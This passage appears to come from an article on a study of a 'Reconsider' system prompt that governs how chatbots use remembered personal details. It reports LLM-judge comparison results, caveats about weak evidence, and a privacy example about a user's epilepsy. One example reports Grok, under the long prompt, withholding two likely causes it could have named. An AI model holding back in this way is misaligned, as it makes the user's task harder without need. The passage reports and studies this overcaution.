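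The same prompt could also make a model hold back too much. Another user was sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the context contained two likely causes, a delayed team project and a lease renewal. With the short prompt, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said that it couldn't guess and asked the user to identify the problem. Grok needed to ask, since the user could have meant either, but naming both would have made the question easier to answer. Leaving them out could also make the chatbot look as if it had forgotten them.

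The researchers compared the two prompts on 80 invented scenarios and five models, which gave 400 pairs of replies. Two language models judged the pairs without knowing which prompt had produced which reply. One judge preferred Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and the short prompt in 21.3%. The other preferred Reconsider in 50.8% and the short prompt in 28.0%. The rest were ties. Reconsider's advantage was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini and uncertain for GPT and Claude.

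These judgments are weak evidence about what users want. The judges agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs, counting ties, and no human rated the replies. The same team wrote both the prompt and the scenarios from the same interviews. A further test suggests that much of the gain came from general advice about conversation in the long prompt. With DeepSeek, the long prompt's net advantage over the short one was 41 points with one judge and 35 with the other. Its advantage over a version that lacked only the memory rules was 10 and 9 points.

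A prompt also can't hide a remembered item from the model, since the item is still in the context and could appear in a reply. *Before Bringing It Up* notes that reliably excluding the item would require a separate step that removes it before the model writes anything.

Helen's team outing shows how hard it can be to ask permission. "Should I take your epilepsy into account?" reveals the diagnosis to her manager. "May I use something personal from an earlier chat?" doesn't, but her manager may wonder what the personal information is, and Helen can't sensibly agree without knowing what the chatbot is referring to. Silently choosing a restaurant beside a station avoids the question but still uses information that she wanted to keep out of the conversation. The chatbot could instead ask "How will people be getting there?", as it would ask any group. Helen can then mention that some of them will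 come by train without anyone learning why.
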